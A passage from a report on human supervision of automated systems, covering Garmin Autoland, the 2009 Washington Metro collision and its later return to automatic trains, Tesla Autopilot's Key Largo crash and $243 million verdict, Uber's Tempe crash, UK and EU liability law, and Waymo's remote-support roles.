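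In practice, Autoland chose the airport, route, runway and rate of descent, and the pilots could only accept all of its choices or cancel them all. Garmin had designed the system to work without a pilot, but the crew was now supervising it without some of the information they needed. The flight manual did not mention that Autoland cannot go round. If a truck had been on the runway, a crew that expected the aircraft to climb away by itself might have waited too long to take over.

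According to The Air Current, if the landing had gone wrong, people would almost certainly have blamed the pilots for using Autoland, whether or not the pilots had what they needed to supervise it. That would have put the pilots partly in a moral crumple zone. The blame would have been only partly unfair, because they had a working disconnect button and time to think, and chose not to disconnect Autoland.

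The controllers believed that nobody on board could fly. Autoland treats a lack of response as a sign of incapacity, but a conscious crew that is happy with what the machine is doing may not respond either. Auto GCAS largely avoids this problem by waiting to act until hardly any alert pilot would still be diving. Autoland cannot wait that long, because an unconscious crew must reach thicker air within minutes.

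Garmin could solve much of this by giving a conscious crew a button that keeps Autoland flying, restores the normal radio and removes the words "pilot incapacitation" from the broadcast. The company says it had spent less time on what a conscious pilot would want and is studying what it can improve. IFATCA is asking for standard messages and controller training because ICAO has no standards for such systems yet. Participants in two European research projects on automatic landings after a crew is incapacitated have not settled who is responsible for keeping other traffic away from an aircraft that chooses its own path.

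## Washington Metro: fifteen years of manual driving after an automatic train crash

Autoland and the fighters' ground-avoidance system take over only in an emergency, but on many city railways a computer drives all day, with or without a person in the cab. Washington's Metro opened in 1976 with trains that could drive themselves. On 22 June 2009 a train in automatic mode hit a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the moving train's operator. Metro's operators then drove by hand for fifteen years, although the fault that caused the crash was not in the part of the system that drives the trains.

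### Protecting a train and driving it

*Automatic train protection* keeps trains apart by calculating the highest safe speed for each stretch of track and sending it to the train through the rails as a *speed command*. If another train is too close ahead, the command is 0 mph and the train stops. A train that receives no command also stops. *Automatic train operation* drives the train, accelerating it, keeping it within the speed command and stopping it at the platform.

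In manual mode, a Metro operator controls the throttle and brakes. The automatic protection still brakes the train if it exceeds the speed command, unless somebody has cut out the protection.

Railway engineers grade automation from 0, where a driver relies on sight alone, to 4, where the train needs no staff.

| Grade | Who drives | Who is on board | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person, with automatic protection | Driver | Washington, 2009 to 2024 |
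| 2 | The automatic system, while a person in the cab watches and can stop the train | Driver | Washington before the crash and again now |
| 3 | The automatic system | An attendant, who can deal with doors and emergencies | London's Docklands Light Railway |
| 4 | The automatic system | Nobody, or nobody with a duty to run the train | Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line |

In this report's terms, grade 2 is supervised automation and grade 4 is full automation, although controllers elsewhere can still stop a grade 4 train. All four grades in the table depend on protection, so a fault in it can endanger passengers whether a person or a computer is driving.

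### How a stopped train disappeared

NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains the failure in detail. Metro's track consists of about 3,000 blocks, each with its own *track circuit*, which detects trains as follows:

1. A transmitter at one end of the block sends an electrical signal into the rails.
2. If the block is empty, the signal reaches a receiver at the other end. The receiver lifts a relay, a type of switch, and the block reads as vacant.
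3. If a train is in the block, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal. The relay drops, and the block reads as occupied.

Most faults are harmless, because a broken wire or a power cut also drops the relay and stops the trains behind. A fault is dangerous if it keeps the relay up while a train is on that stretch of track.

At Fort Totten, the transmitter's amplifier produced a stray signal that reached the receiver through the metal equipment rack instead of the rails. On 17 June a crew replaced the device that connects the circuit to the track, and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent before the relay would lift. This made the stray signal strong enough to hold the relay up by itself, so for five days the circuit detected almost no trains.

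Metro's equipment sends speed commands only to track blocks it detects as occupied, so each undetected train stopped receiving commands and began to brake. Most coasted into the next block, where the system detected them again. Operators often lost speed commands briefly in heavy traffic, and the NTSB found no record that anyone had reported these losses.

On 22 June the operator of train 214 was driving by hand, against the rules, because he did not trust automatic operation to stop in the right place at stations. He was close behind another train and entered the 738-foot block at about 25 mph, although the system allowed 45. His train lost its speed command and stopped entirely inside the block. Train 112 was following in automatic mode.

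| Time | Train 112 |
|---|---|
| 4:56:41 p.m. | The speed command drops from 55 mph to 0 |
| About 4:57:03 | The train stops; the operator tells passengers that there is a train ahead |
| 4:57:20 | The command returns to 55 mph and the train accelerates |
| Shortly before 4:58:08 | It hits train 214, which has been standing for about 49 seconds |

The trains collided at about 44 to 49 mph. The rear car of train 214 pushed through 63 feet of train 112's front car, which was about 75 feet long. All nine people who died were in that front car.

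### What the operator could see and do

The track curved, and a fence blocked part of the view. When investigators repeated the approach, they could see part of the standing train from about 1,180 feet away and all of it from 470 feet. Train 112's operator had pressed the emergency brake button, but nobody knows exactly when. If she had pressed it the moment the whole train came into view, her train would still have hit the standing train at about 24 mph. If she had pressed it three seconds later, the speed would have been 44 mph.

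The NTSB concluded that the operator did not have enough time. However, its figures imply that the train needed roughly 600 feet to stop, so braking at the first partial view of the train ahead would have prevented the collision. She had seven or eight seconds to decide to brake. But operators on a busy line often see part of a train round a curve, and she would have had to realise both that this one was standing still and that the automatic protection had failed. Less than a minute earlier, the system had correctly stopped her train for the same train.

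The train operator's trust in the automatic protection was probably well calibrated, since it had almost always worked, but that trust gave her no reason to doubt this particular speed command.

Four years earlier, operators had caught a similar failure. In June 2005 a track circuit between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn stations twice failed to detect a stopped train. Each time, the operator of the next train, which was running in automatic mode, saw the danger and braked. The operators estimated that they stopped about 50 feet and 20 feet from the train ahead.

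### The warnings before the crash

After the 2005 near-collisions, Metro's engineers found that a track circuit could detect a train at either end of the circuit but miss one in the middle. They told technicians to test the middle too, and wrote software that searched past records for trains that the circuits had stopped detecting. By 2009, none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed was familiar with the improved test, and Metro could not produce records showing that anyone was running the software regularly.

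The control centre received about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week. Metro classed them as minor, and the software deleted them after 60 seconds if nobody responded. As on Viking Sky, there were so many alarms that people learned very little from them. Metro had an open repair order for the faulty circuit for five days, but nobody acted on it.

The NTSB blamed the circuit's manufacturer, whose business Alstom had since taken over, and the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs Metro. It said that WMATA's failure to use the improved test routinely was a cause of the crash, and criticised WMATA's safety culture and its regulators. Neither train's operator was blamed for the failure of the automatic system, so neither became a moral crumple zone.

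### Did driving by hand fix the fault?

After the crash, Metro put every train into manual mode, though the NTSB had not asked for this in its recommendations. The NTSB wanted Metro to replace that generation of circuit equipment, test the rest regularly and install software that would raise an alarm as soon as the system stopped detecting a train. It also pointed out that the faulty circuit missed trains whether they were driven manually or automatically, and that the same protection applied in both modes. Metro's engineers later found stray oscillation in 208 track circuits, eight of which needed immediate correction.

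Manual driving still made some sense as a temporary measure. While nobody knew which circuits could fail to detect a train, a manual driver might approach more cautiously than the computer, as train 214's operator had done. But a manual driver in train 112 would have received the same 55 mph command, rounded the same curve and had the same reason to set off. The operators who prevented the 2005 collisions were supervising automatic trains, so Metro could have a person watching the track without manual driving.

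Fifteen years of manual driving is much harder to justify on these grounds. Manual driving also brought risks, because drivers sometimes pass red signals. The problem became serious enough for the Federal Transit Administration to publish a report on Metro, *Stop Signal Overrun Investigation* (2016).

### Back to automatic driving

Metro needed the agreement of the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), its current regulator, before each line could return to automatic operation. The Red Line returned on 15 December 2024, the Green and Yellow lines on 23 May 2025, and the Blue, Orange and Silver lines on 15 June 2025.

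Trains soon began to have *station overruns*, in which a train that should stop at a station fails to stop within the platform. According to the WMSC (2026), the train may hit track workers or equipment, passengers may be unable to get out onto the platform in an emergency, and police may be unable to board.

WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025) reports 538 overruns from 1 January to 29 October 2025, when trains ran mostly in automatic mode, compared with 111 in the same months of 2024, when operators drove mostly by hand. In spring 2025, the commission's engineer Paul Smith said the system "cannot be relied upon to make station stops at fixed locations", according to WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service*. The commission did not order Metro to stop running trains automatically. Its chief executive said the commission wanted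 to give Metro a chance to solve the problem, while another official worried about more than 1,000 overruns a year across the system, according to FOX 5's *Washington Metrorail Safety Commission raises concerns about automated trains, overruns*.

The current number of station overruns seems to be well above that. WMATA (2026) reported an average of 7.5 a day in June 2026, or about 2,700 a year. The 2025 count works out at fewer than two a day, so either overruns have become much more common or the two figures count different things. The commission's own numbers also conflict. WMSC's *Arlington Cemetery Train Approach Speed Adjustment* (2025) gives 580 overruns for June 2025 alone, more than the ten-month total of 538. Overruns clearly rose, but it is hard to say by how much.

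The main benefits of automatic operation are faster trips and fewer trains passing stop signals. WMATA's *ATO Riders Advisory Council update* (2025) says that an end-to-end trip on the Red Line fell from 70 minutes to 66, with a further cut to 62 planned for 22 June 2025. By June 2026, the average passenger's trip had fallen from 25 minutes to 23.5.

The same update reports no *red signal overruns* (trains passing a stop signal without permission) on the Red Line in its first months of automatic operation, and three on the lines still in manual mode. This is weak evidence that automation prevents overruns, because the Red Line is about a quarter of the system. If automation made no difference, there would still be about a 42 per cent chance of all three happening on other lines.

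WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun Events Presented at May 13 2025 Public Meeting* (2025) found that automatic operation could have prevented six of the 42 red signal overruns since 2021. Most of the others happened in rail yards or in situations where trains would not have been running automatically.

Six red signal overruns in a little over four years is about 1.4 a year. Automatic operation seems to have added roughly 520 station overruns a year by the commission's ten-month count, or about 2,600 by WMATA's latest figure. If the expected-value test counts only these two kinds of event, automatic operation makes Metro safer only if the average red signal overrun is at least 370 times as harmful as the average station overrun, or 1,900 times on the higher count. That is possible, since passing a red signal can lead to a collision and most station overruns probably just make people late, but the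 counts alone don't show whether it is true.

### The button that cancelled the stop

Operators caused some of the overruns. The Red Line had had 133 overruns in total by late January 2025, 119 of them in automatic mode, according to WMSC's *ATO Training Inspection* (2025). Metro identified two buttons as possible causes, one that stops automatic operation and one that cancels a station stop. In WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025), Smith explains that the cancel button overrides the automatic system and can make a train run past the platform.

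The button was an override that a person could use by mistake to cancel a protective action. When the commission approved automatic operation on the last three lines, it required Metro to disable the button on its newest trains, the 7000 series. This seems right, because an operator who wants to stop a train needs a brake rather than a way to cancel a stop.

Metro also had to correct the automatic driving system. Trains calculate their braking using trackside sensors that measure the distance to the platform, starting about 2,700 feet away. At Arlington Cemetery station, engineers cut the approach speed from 65 to 50 mph. In a November 2025 test of new software for the 7000 series, one train stopped with an error before McPherson Square station, and another run ended with the train halfway along the platform.

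These measures may have helped at first. Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025) reports 25 overruns in the first ten days on the Green and Yellow lines, ten fewer than on the Red Line. But overruns rose again when the last three lines switched to automatic operation.

### Why the two periods are not a clean experiment

Metro raised its speed limits as it returned to automatic driving in 2024 and 2025, so changes in performance over those years don't reflect only the difference between human and automatic driving. WMATA's *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation* says that limits on outer parts of the Blue, Orange and Silver lines would rise from 55 mph to 65 or 75 mph in places. Faster trains shorten trips whether a person or a computer drives, and they are harder to stop accurately.

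Metro also chooses when to use automatic mode. The GW Hatchet's *metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025) reports that operators drive by hand in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, and when people are working on the line. Manual driving therefore happens in many of the hardest conditions, which makes automatic driving look better than it is.

Other differences make automatic driving look worse. Operators were new to supervising it, and software faults in one type of train may be fixable. But the 538 overruns include several months when only the Red Line was automatic, so the total understates how often a fully automatic system would overrun. A fairer test would compare the same stations and train types at the same speeds, with Metro choosing the mode at random on ordinary days.

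### When somebody cuts out the protection

Since the return to automatic driving, some of the commission's most worrying findings have concerned trains running without automatic protection. WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection* (2026) examines the night of 18 February 2026, when four trains in a row lost their speed commands at Capitol South station. Controllers let each operator cut out the protection so the train could move.

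Under Metro's rules, cutting out a train's automatic protection is a last resort. Passengers must get off, controllers must keep the track ahead clear, and the train may normally go no faster than 15 mph. Controllers followed all these rules for one of four trains. For the other three, they kept the track clear but left the passengers on board and gave no speed limit. Two days later, near West Falls Church, an operator who had cut out the protection went faster than 15 mph and passed a red signal.

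In June 2026 the commission inspected seven more cases in two days in which operators used a mode that lets a train move without speed commands, according to WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop and Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026). The inspection report lists 11 red signal overruns in the first half of 2026, almost as many as the 12 in all of 2025. The commission had already called the increase statistically significant in April, after six overruns in 98 days. That seems too strong, because at the 2025 rate six or more would happen by chance in about one 98-day period in ten.

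WMATA says that no train has passed a red signal in automatic mode, but this excludes incidents that follow a failure of automatic operation. When a train loses its speed commands, a person takes over, and any red signal the train then passes counts as a manual error. To judge automatic operation fairly, Metro would have to count these incidents too.

### Trains with nobody to help

An unattended train has no driver to take over after a fault. Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line has run without drivers since it opened in 1998. *LRT Kelana Jaya Line incidents up this year, main cause is e-brake* (2026) reports that the line had one incident for every 749 km travelled between January and August 2026, compared with one for every 1,066 km a year earlier. Train faults cause 90 per cent of disruptions, and automatic emergency braking accounts for two-thirds of those. The brakes come on when speed readings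 from the wheel sensors differ by more than 5 per cent, which worn cables or track vibration can cause.

Many of these stops are probably false actions. They result from using a system that stops trains when it cannot confirm that moving is safe, as Metro's does when a speed command disappears. Stopping protects the train from a collision, but passengers may be stuck between stations until staff can restart the train or reach them.

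The worst accident on the Kelana Jaya line happened in May 2021, when an empty train under manual control went the wrong way and hit an automatic train carrying 213 passengers, injuring more than 200 people. But automation can also fail with nobody there to stop the train. In 2019 a broken wire kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors of an unattended train in Yokohama. The train left a terminal in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen passengers. Two accidents are too few to show whether unattended metros are safer than staffed ones.

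Evacuation is the strongest argument for having someone on board. After the Fort Totten crash, train 214's operator opened a door with the emergency release, reported the collision, asked for the power to be cut and went back to help trapped passengers. An unattended metro has to rely on intercoms, cameras, remote power controls and staff who travel to the train, and passengers may not wait for them. In July 2014, after two breakdowns on Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain, some passengers forced the doors open and walked along the elevated track. When people are on the track, controllers have to stop nearby trains, which can strand more passengers.

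A driver does not guarantee a quick evacuation, however. WTOP's *Metrorail safety commission details ongoing safety investigations* (2021) describes a train that broke down near Rhode Island Avenue station in March 2021. Passengers waited nearly 90 minutes, and two got out on their own, one while the third rail was still electrified.

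## Tesla Autopilot: the driver as supervisor

Washington's Metro employs people to watch its automatic trains, whereas a Tesla on Autopilot relies on its driver, who usually has no training in supervising automation. On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, a driver using Autopilot reached down for his phone and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. A federal jury later assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla.

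### What Autopilot does and what it leaves to the driver

Autopilot in 2019 consisted mainly of Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which kept a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead, and Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. This made it a Level 2 system, which the driver has to supervise. The driver also decides when to use each feature, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which sets out the facts of the Key Largo case. Tesla's newer Full Self-Driving (FSD) also makes turns and responds to traffic lights, but it is still Level 2, so the driver has the same duties.

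Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, "with a fully attentive driver", but drivers could switch it on elsewhere, including on two-lane country roads.

A car cannot measure attention directly, so the 2019 Model S checked for *steering torque*, the slight turning force that a hand puts on the wheel. If a driver ignored its warnings, a "strikeout" switched Autopilot off until the driver put the car in park and then back into drive. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes owners sharing tricks to fool the check, such as wedging an orange or a water bottle in the wheel. A driver could also pass the check by keeping one hand on the wheel while looking at a phone.

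In 2021 Tesla began using the cabin camera, in cars that had one, to check whether the driver was looking at the road. This is a better measure than torque, but people can look at something without noticing it, as the students in Manzey's experiment did.

### What US regulators found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It excluded about half, for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

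NHTSA concluded that Autopilot checked the driver only weakly, while its strong, easily engaged control encouraged confidence. It also thought the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to overtrust the system. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added more prominent alerts and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not restrict Autosteer to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate, noting 20 crashes in updated cars.

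These counts show how supervision fails, but not whether drivers crash more often with Autopilot than without it. Finding that out would require comparing similar drivers on similar roads. Tesla has published figures that make Autopilot look much safer than ordinary driving, but people use it mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

NHTSA is now concentrating on FSD. In March 2026 it upgraded an investigation of about 3.2 million cars, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, sun glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras. The car did not recognise the problem, or did not warn the driver until just before the crash. Tesla's later fix would have affected only three of the nine. A driver who can still see the road can hardly be expected to know that the cameras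 are failing.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests for information, according to 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which cites Electrek. The requests covered 15 marketing claims and a 2024 change that turned a red warning yellow and removed its sound. The public can see little of the evidence. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the documents on the investigation's page were redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction.

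Federal records include three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot or FSD was engaged (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash. After a Tesla drove into a family's house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

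### A simulator study of drivers as supervisors

Philosophers and engineers use the term *meaningful human control* for a standard that automated systems should meet. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who is aware of being responsible. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested how far drivers of a partly automated car feel they have such control.

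They recruited 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 at Delft University of Technology. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car drove at a fixed 50 km/h along a country road and overtook slower traffic while other vehicles came the other way. The participants could only steer. After one trial without automation, each drove four trials in each of two modes:

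- In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the computer both turn the wheel all the time, and each can feel the other's force.
- In *traded control*, the computer steers until the driver turns the wheel hard enough to take over. It takes control back after the driver lets go for about a second. Autosteer also gives way when the driver turns the wheel, though it does not take control back by itself.

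In every automated trial the computer steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not seen the rider, and only the driver could prevent a collision. Drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations faster under shared control, came less close to hitting the motorcyclist, and needed less force on the wheel. A driver who is already steering seems to correct the computer sooner than one who is waiting to step in.

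The drivers' feelings were a poor guide to how well they supervised. After each trial they scored their sense of control, responsibility, safety and trust. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these scores and the driving data but confirmed only one, that drivers felt less understood by the car the more they and the computer steered against each other. Drivers who reacted later felt more in control, the opposite of the prediction. Some said they felt less responsible when their hands were off the wheel or the road was monotonous, the conditions in which Level 2 systems are mostly used.

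The sample was small, young and drawn from one university, and George and colleagues treat the results as a trial of their method. The study probably makes supervision look easier than it is. Participants knew the automation might cause a collision, it failed in every trial, and they drove for only about 14 minutes. An owner may use Autopilot for months before it makes a dangerous mistake.

### The Key Largo crash

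George McGee had owned his Model S for about three months and had bought it partly for his 100-mile drive home from Boca Raton to Key Largo. On Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road, Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph. McGee held the accelerator down and drove at 62 mph, which overrode the cap but left Autosteer on. Sixty-six seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

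The driver was on the phone to an airline when he dropped the phone and bent down to pick it up. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light, and an SUV stood on the far side. The car's computer detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it gave no audible warning and did not apply the emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and showed a visual alert, which did not help the driver because he was looking at the floor.

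McGee accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, that gave him roughly 11 seconds. Stopping from that speed takes something like 300 feet, including a second and a half to react, so he could have looked up seven seconds after the junction came into view and still stopped in time. When Autopilot shut off, the car was about 150 feet from the SUV, too close to stop even if he had braked at once.

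The car had recorded many signs that the driver was a poor supervisor. In three months he had received 23 strikeouts, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued on Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from a second.

### The case for Tesla and the case against it

Tesla mainly argues that the driver, McGee, caused the crash and admitted it. McGee told the emergency operator, "I dropped my phone. Oh my God." He later testified that he knew before the crash that stopping at signs was his job. Every time a driver turned on Autosteer, the car displayed a message to keep hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) added that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, and that in tests, none of the most advanced cars of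 2019 could have avoided the crash at his speed.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes the three technologies at issue: software that blocks Autopilot on unsuitable roads (*geofencing*), camera monitoring of the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber, which supports Tesla on appeal, argues that none was standard in 2019. It also argues that braking for objects beside the road would cause false actions, in which the car brakes for nothing and the one behind hits it. The Chamber thinks that Tesla might have avoided liability by offering no driver assistance, and that such verdicts could discourage carmakers from offering features that save lives.

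The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had created a foreseeable risk and done too little to guard against it. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable conditions and find better ways of sensing whether drivers are engaged. Tesla did not respond. In a video, Tesla claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and two days before the crash in this case Elon Musk, the chief executive, predicted that human intervention would soon make the car less safe. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself.

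Nothing showed that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's statements, which weakens the evidence on marketing. The plaintiffs' expert, Mary Cummings, also conceded that she had no study showing that the word "Autopilot" confused drivers. But McGee said he had probably watched videos of people driving Teslas with their hands off the wheel. He knew he was responsible, but he believed the car would not hit a parked vehicle. A warning that repeats the driver's legal duty does little to correct that belief.

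Geofencing might not have saved Benavides Leon, since the plaintiffs' experts accepted that it would not have stopped McGee from accelerating and that he might have dropped his phone in an ordinary car. The strikeout rule is a better target for criticism. Cummings thought the measures in the 2023 recall would "probably" have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day. Suspending him would not have required better sensors, and a mistaken suspension does little harm, because the driver only has to drive the car. Whether McGee would have paid attention without Autopilot is still a guess, as Tesla says.

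### How the damages reached $243 million

Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial because there was enough evidence that defects in Autopilot were a "substantial factor" in the injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025). On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable.

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides Leon's side. Tesla's 33 per cent share came to $23.1 million and $19.5 million, or $42.57 million in total. McGee's 67 per cent would be about $86 million, but he will not pay it because he had settled with the plaintiffs earlier and was not a defendant, according to The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025).

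The jury then added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Tesla alone owes these, and together with the earlier $42.57 million they bring its total to $242.57 million. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury was instructed to consider Tesla's knowledge of the danger, the degree of its misconduct and its financial resources.

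Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026. She said that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of all three states support it (凤凰网科技, 2026, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*). The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot's defects contributed to the crash and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla again urged the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).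 The court has not yet ruled.

Florida normally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Bloom measured the $200 million punitive award against the full compensation of $129 million, which puts it well within the limit. Tesla and its supporters want to measure it against the $42.57 million in compensation that Tesla itself owes.

| Possible result | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
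|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| No punitive damages | $42.6m | None | $42.6m |
| Tesla wins on liability | None | None | Nothing |

Tesla's argument for a lower limit seems strong. The Chamber points out that under Bloom's method a company with 1 per cent of the fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could owe $3 million in punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which also supports Tesla, argues that the court should remove the punitive damages entirely because Tesla complied with industry standards, tried to reduce misuse and was not the party mainly at fault. In 2025 a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages against Tesla over another fatal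 Autopilot crash, partly because Tesla had complied with industry standards.

Throwing out the finding of liability is harder to justify. The jury had already given McGee twice as much blame as Tesla, and his recklessness does not explain why the car kept letting him use Autopilot after 23 strikeouts.

### The Uber test car in Arizona

The law treated the human supervisor very differently after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Uber's experimental software was driving the Volvo, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

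The NTSB found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her previous movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second before acting. Uber had built in this delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. So Uber had accepted more missed hazards in exchange for less unnecessary braking, and relied on one person to catch them.

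Vasquez was looking down towards a phone streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures and its failure to guard against complacency. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

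Vasquez comes closer than McGee to being a moral crumple zone, because she had no say in the delay, the disabled brakes or the decision to have her work alone. But watching the road was her whole job, and she could have stopped the car. The outcomes also differ because her case was criminal and McGee's was civil. A civil jury can assign Tesla a third of the fault, but a criminal court has to convict or acquit each defendant, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

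### The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on. The Act calls this person the *user-in-charge*. If the car speeds or runs a red light, regulators deal with the company that obtained the authorisation. That company has to keep the car safe and can be fined or lose its authorisation.

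The user-in-charge still has to be fit to drive, insure the car and make sure that children wear seat belts. They also have to take back control when the car signals them to. The Act requires the car to give them enough time to do so, and the protection ends once that time is up. The car therefore has to detect that a handover is needed, whereas a Level 2 driver has to notice the problem without being told.

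The Act would not have protected McGee, because it covers only features the government has authorised as self-driving, and a car that needs a person to watch the road cannot qualify. It does address the overtrust the plaintiffs complained about, by making it an offence to market a car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself when it has no such authorisation.

Most of this does not apply yet. The government still has to write the detailed rules, and it aims to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

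### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's Directive 2024/2853 on compensation for victims replaces rules from 1985 under which a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not negligent. The new directive makes clear that software is a product, including AI systems and software supplied over the internet. A carmaker can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if an update caused it, or if it arose because the company did not supply a safety update that it could have supplied.

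Victims will find it easier to prove their case because a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and, if it refuses, must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. In the Key Largo case, the plaintiffs hired a forensic expert to recover crash data that Tesla had denied having, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Tesla says Bloom found that the company had not withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith.

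The directive would also divide liability differently. It keeps the 1985 directive's rule that a manufacturer owes a victim no less when someone else, such as the driver, was also at fault. If a European court found a car like McGee's defective, the maker could owe the bystanders all of their compensation and then have to try to recover part of it from the driver. It could owe less if the injured person was at fault, so a driver hurt while supervising badly might recover little or nothing. The directive provides only for compensation, so it has no equivalent of the $200 million.

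EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It applies to products that companies put on the market after that date, so the 1985 rules will still cover the cars already on the road.

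## Waymo: passengers with no controls

Unlike a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a passenger in a driverless taxi is not expected to catch the system's mistakes and has almost no means of doing so. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading driverless taxi service in the United States. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), it operates in 15 metropolitan areas and provides more than half a million trips a week. The cars have steering wheels, but Waymo tells passengers not to touch them.

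### Who decides what

Waymo classes its system as Level 4, which means nobody in the car has to step in. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) contains the passenger safety plan it sent to California's Public Utilities Commission in January. The plan describes several teams that support the software remotely.

| Who | What they decide or do |
|---|---|
| Software | Steers, brakes, chooses the route and the stopping place, and asks for help |
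| Remote Assistance | Answers the software's questions and suggests, for example, a way round an obstruction |
| Event Response | Talks to police and fire crews, and can let the police switch the car to manual driving |
| Rider Support | Talks to passengers, calls 911, and can end a trip |
| Passenger | Chooses the destination, can ask the car to pull over, and can get out |

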